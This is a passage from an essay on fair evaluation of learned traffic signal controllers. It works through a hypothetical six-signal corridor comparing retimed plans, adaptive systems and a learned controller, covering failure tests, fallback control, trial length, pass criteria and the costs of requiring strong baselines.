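A deployment claim requires comparisons with both the existing controller and the best conventional alternative, because the owner has to decide whether to replace the current system and what to install instead. The learned controller doesn't have to beat the best conventional one. If it performs as well as SCOOT, a conventional adaptive traffic signal system, at half the cost, a city may sensibly choose it.

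### A corridor of six signals

Suppose a city has six traffic signals along two kilometres of main road. They run fixed timing plans that engineers last updated six years ago. Each approach has loop detectors, but the city uses them only to count traffic. A supplier offers the city a learned controller that it says is ready for use. The controller works best with cameras.

The city first builds a simulation and checks that it reproduces measured journey times. It uses twenty recorded days for training and tuning, and another twenty from different seasons for testing. Every controller gets up to ten engineer-days and 1,000 processor-hours. Tuning may stop early if the last fifth of the trials reduced delay by less than 0.5%. All controllers must keep the same minimum green times, pedestrian times and safe intervals between conflicting greens.

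The learned controller gets five training runs within its budget. The supplier chooses one using the tuning days, and the city reports the spread of results from all five on the test days. The table gives invented results for the average delay per vehicle over the whole corridor.

| Controller | With loops (s) | With cameras (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Installed plans, current settings | 60 | 60 |
| Fixed plans, retimed | 53 | 53 |
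| Coordinated actuated control, optimised | 51 | 50 |
| Coordinated max pressure | 54 | 49 |
| Commercial adaptive system | 48 | 48 |
| Learned controller | 50 | 46 |

The supplier could truthfully advertise a 23% reduction in delay, from 60 seconds to 46. But retiming the old plans would achieve half of that reduction, and the adaptive system would achieve 12 of the 14 seconds using the existing loops. The learned controller reduces delay by 2 seconds more than the adaptive system only if the city buys cameras; without them, its delay is 2 seconds longer.

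#### Failures and safety measures

The city then repeats the simulation with the following problems, and every controller in the table has to face them:

- The detectors on one approach fail for a day, and later all the detectors fail.
- Signal changes take effect 30 seconds late, the kind of problem that did the most harm in the tests by Al Rafi and colleagues.
- The link to the central computer is down for two hours in the evening rush.
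- A crash blocks one lane for 45 minutes.
- Traffic after a football match is 20% heavier than anything in the training data.
- A fire engine interrupts the normal sequence three times in ten minutes.

Besides average delay, the city records the longest 5% of pedestrian waits, delays to buses, and the number of minutes in which a queue blocks the junction behind it. On the street, it also measures safety by recording vehicles that run a red light, sudden braking near the junctions, and pedestrians who cross on red. It logs every forbidden signal change that the learned controller requests, even when other equipment blocks the request.

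Crashes are the most direct measure of safety, but they are too rare for a trial to detect anything except a very large change. Suppose the corridor has 12 injury crashes a year. If the two controllers are equally safe, the city would need about 370 crashes with each to have an 80% chance of ruling out a 20% increase, which would take about 31 years per controller. The city therefore has to rely on more frequent events, which are useful only to the extent that they predict crashes.

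The fallback is an ordinary actuated controller in each roadside cabinet. It enforces the minimum greens and safe intervals at all times, and takes over if the learned controller stops responding or a queue reaches the previous junction. Engineers test it every month by disconnecting the learned controller at a quiet hour. They do the same for the adaptive system, which can also lose its connection.

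#### The street trial

The city tests three controllers on the street: the installed plans, the commercial adaptive system and the learned controller with cameras. Each runs for one week in every three-week block, in random order. The analysis leaves out the first day after each change so that leftover queues and engineers' adjustments do not affect the comparison.

The safety measures determine how long the trial must last. Suppose about 200 vehicles run a red light each week, and the city accepts the learned controller if the 95% confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 10% over the installed plans. After eight weeks with each controller, an equally safe learned controller would pass about 77% of the time. If all three safety measures were equally frequent and independent, it would pass all of them 46% of the time. With sixteen weeks for each controller, these chances rise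 to 97% and 91%. The city therefore runs the trial for 48 weeks, which also covers most of the year's weather. Real counts vary more than this calculation assumes, so 48 weeks may be a little short.

A 10% margin is weaker than the GAMAB rule because a small increase in risk can go unnoticed. But with no margin, the learned controller would have to be clearly safer than the old plans to pass, and an equally safe one would almost always fail.

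Suppose the average delay in a week typically varies by 3 seconds for reasons unrelated to the controller. If the street averages match the simulation, the learned controller saves 14 seconds compared with the installed plans, with a 95% confidence interval from about 12 to 16 seconds. Its advantage over the adaptive system is 2 seconds, with an interval from just below zero to about 4. The city would need about 36 weeks with each controller to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference this small, so it has to rely mainly on the simulation for that comparison.

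Before the trial starts, the city publishes its rule for passing the learned controller:

1. For each of the three safety measures, the confidence interval rules out an increase of more than 10% over the installed plans, and no forbidden signal change reaches the street.
2. The confidence interval for the reduction in average delay lies entirely above 5% of the installed plans' delay.
3. In each simulated failure, delay with the learned controller and its fallback is at most 10% higher than with the adaptive system and its fallback.
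4. The fallback takes over within five seconds in every monthly test.

If the learned controller passes, the city can say that the controller is ready for this corridor, but not that it has been shown to outperform the adaptive system in the field. The choice between them should depend on price, maintenance and whether the city wants cameras for other reasons. The result also doesn't show that the learned controller is ready for a different corridor, where the street layout could change the ranking, as it did in the simulations.

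### Cost, closed systems and slower innovation

The proposal would make studies more expensive. Tuning the four alternatives to the installed plans could take 40 engineer-days, or about $40,000 at the rate of $1,000 a day mentioned earlier, not counting cameras or a year of street tests. That is too much for six signals, but if the city has 300 similar signals and uses the results to decide what to install at all of them, the tuning costs about $133 per signal.

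Much of the work also needs doing only once. Khabbazi and colleagues cite a house where installing MPC took 190 engineer-days, 150 of them on tasks that would not recur at the next house. Researchers who reuse an established controller can avoid much of that initial effort. They often already have a suitable simulator, because researchers in every RL field trial in the review trained their controller in simulation before installing it. Adding a conventional controller to that simulator is much easier than starting from nothing.

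A small town still can't be expected to run a 48-week trial. It could retime its existing signals, compare the learned controller with the new timings, and rely on a larger authority's tests at similar junctions for the rest of the evidence. A national transport agency could pay for those tests and publish them, since many towns would benefit.

Commercial secrecy is a harder problem for researchers than for buyers. A city can invite the suppliers of both systems to bid, provided each tunes its own product and accepts the same tests. Each supplier then has a reason to make its controller perform well. McCann FitzGerald notes that, under the draft guidelines, operators may use procurement documents to require compliance with the high-risk rules. A city could include its required baselines in the same documents.

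If a research group can't obtain the commercial system, it should use the best open alternative and state which comparison is missing. For example, it could claim that its controller beat optimised actuated control and coordinated max pressure, but not that it beat the best available control.

Under the proposal, researchers can still publish feasibility studies of new ideas that cannot yet beat the best conventional control. These studies can use a simple tuned baseline, and the proposal restricts only what researchers may claim from them. McGreivy and Hakim similarly argue that journals should not reject a paper because its method failed to beat the baseline, but may reject one for a poor comparison.

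They also recommend registered reports, in which reviewers assess the planned experiments before anyone runs them. If the plan is sound, the journal agrees to publish the results whichever method wins. The format would suit a final comparison between a learned controller and a tuned adaptive system, because neither side could change the baseline after seeing the results. It would suit early development less well, since designers often change a controller after every test.

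Shared baselines would reduce the extra work for small groups. The maintainers of RESCO could add an optimised actuated controller, and those of BOPTEST could add one that uses advance information about changes in the comfort limits. McGreivy and Hakim propose that funding agencies pay specialists in a field to set challenge problems for machine-learning researchers, with clear measures and, where needed, a standard baseline. For traffic signals, a grant could pay experienced signal engineers to tune conventional controllers on a few real networks and publish the settings. Other groups could then test new learned controllers against these baselines without repeating the tuning.
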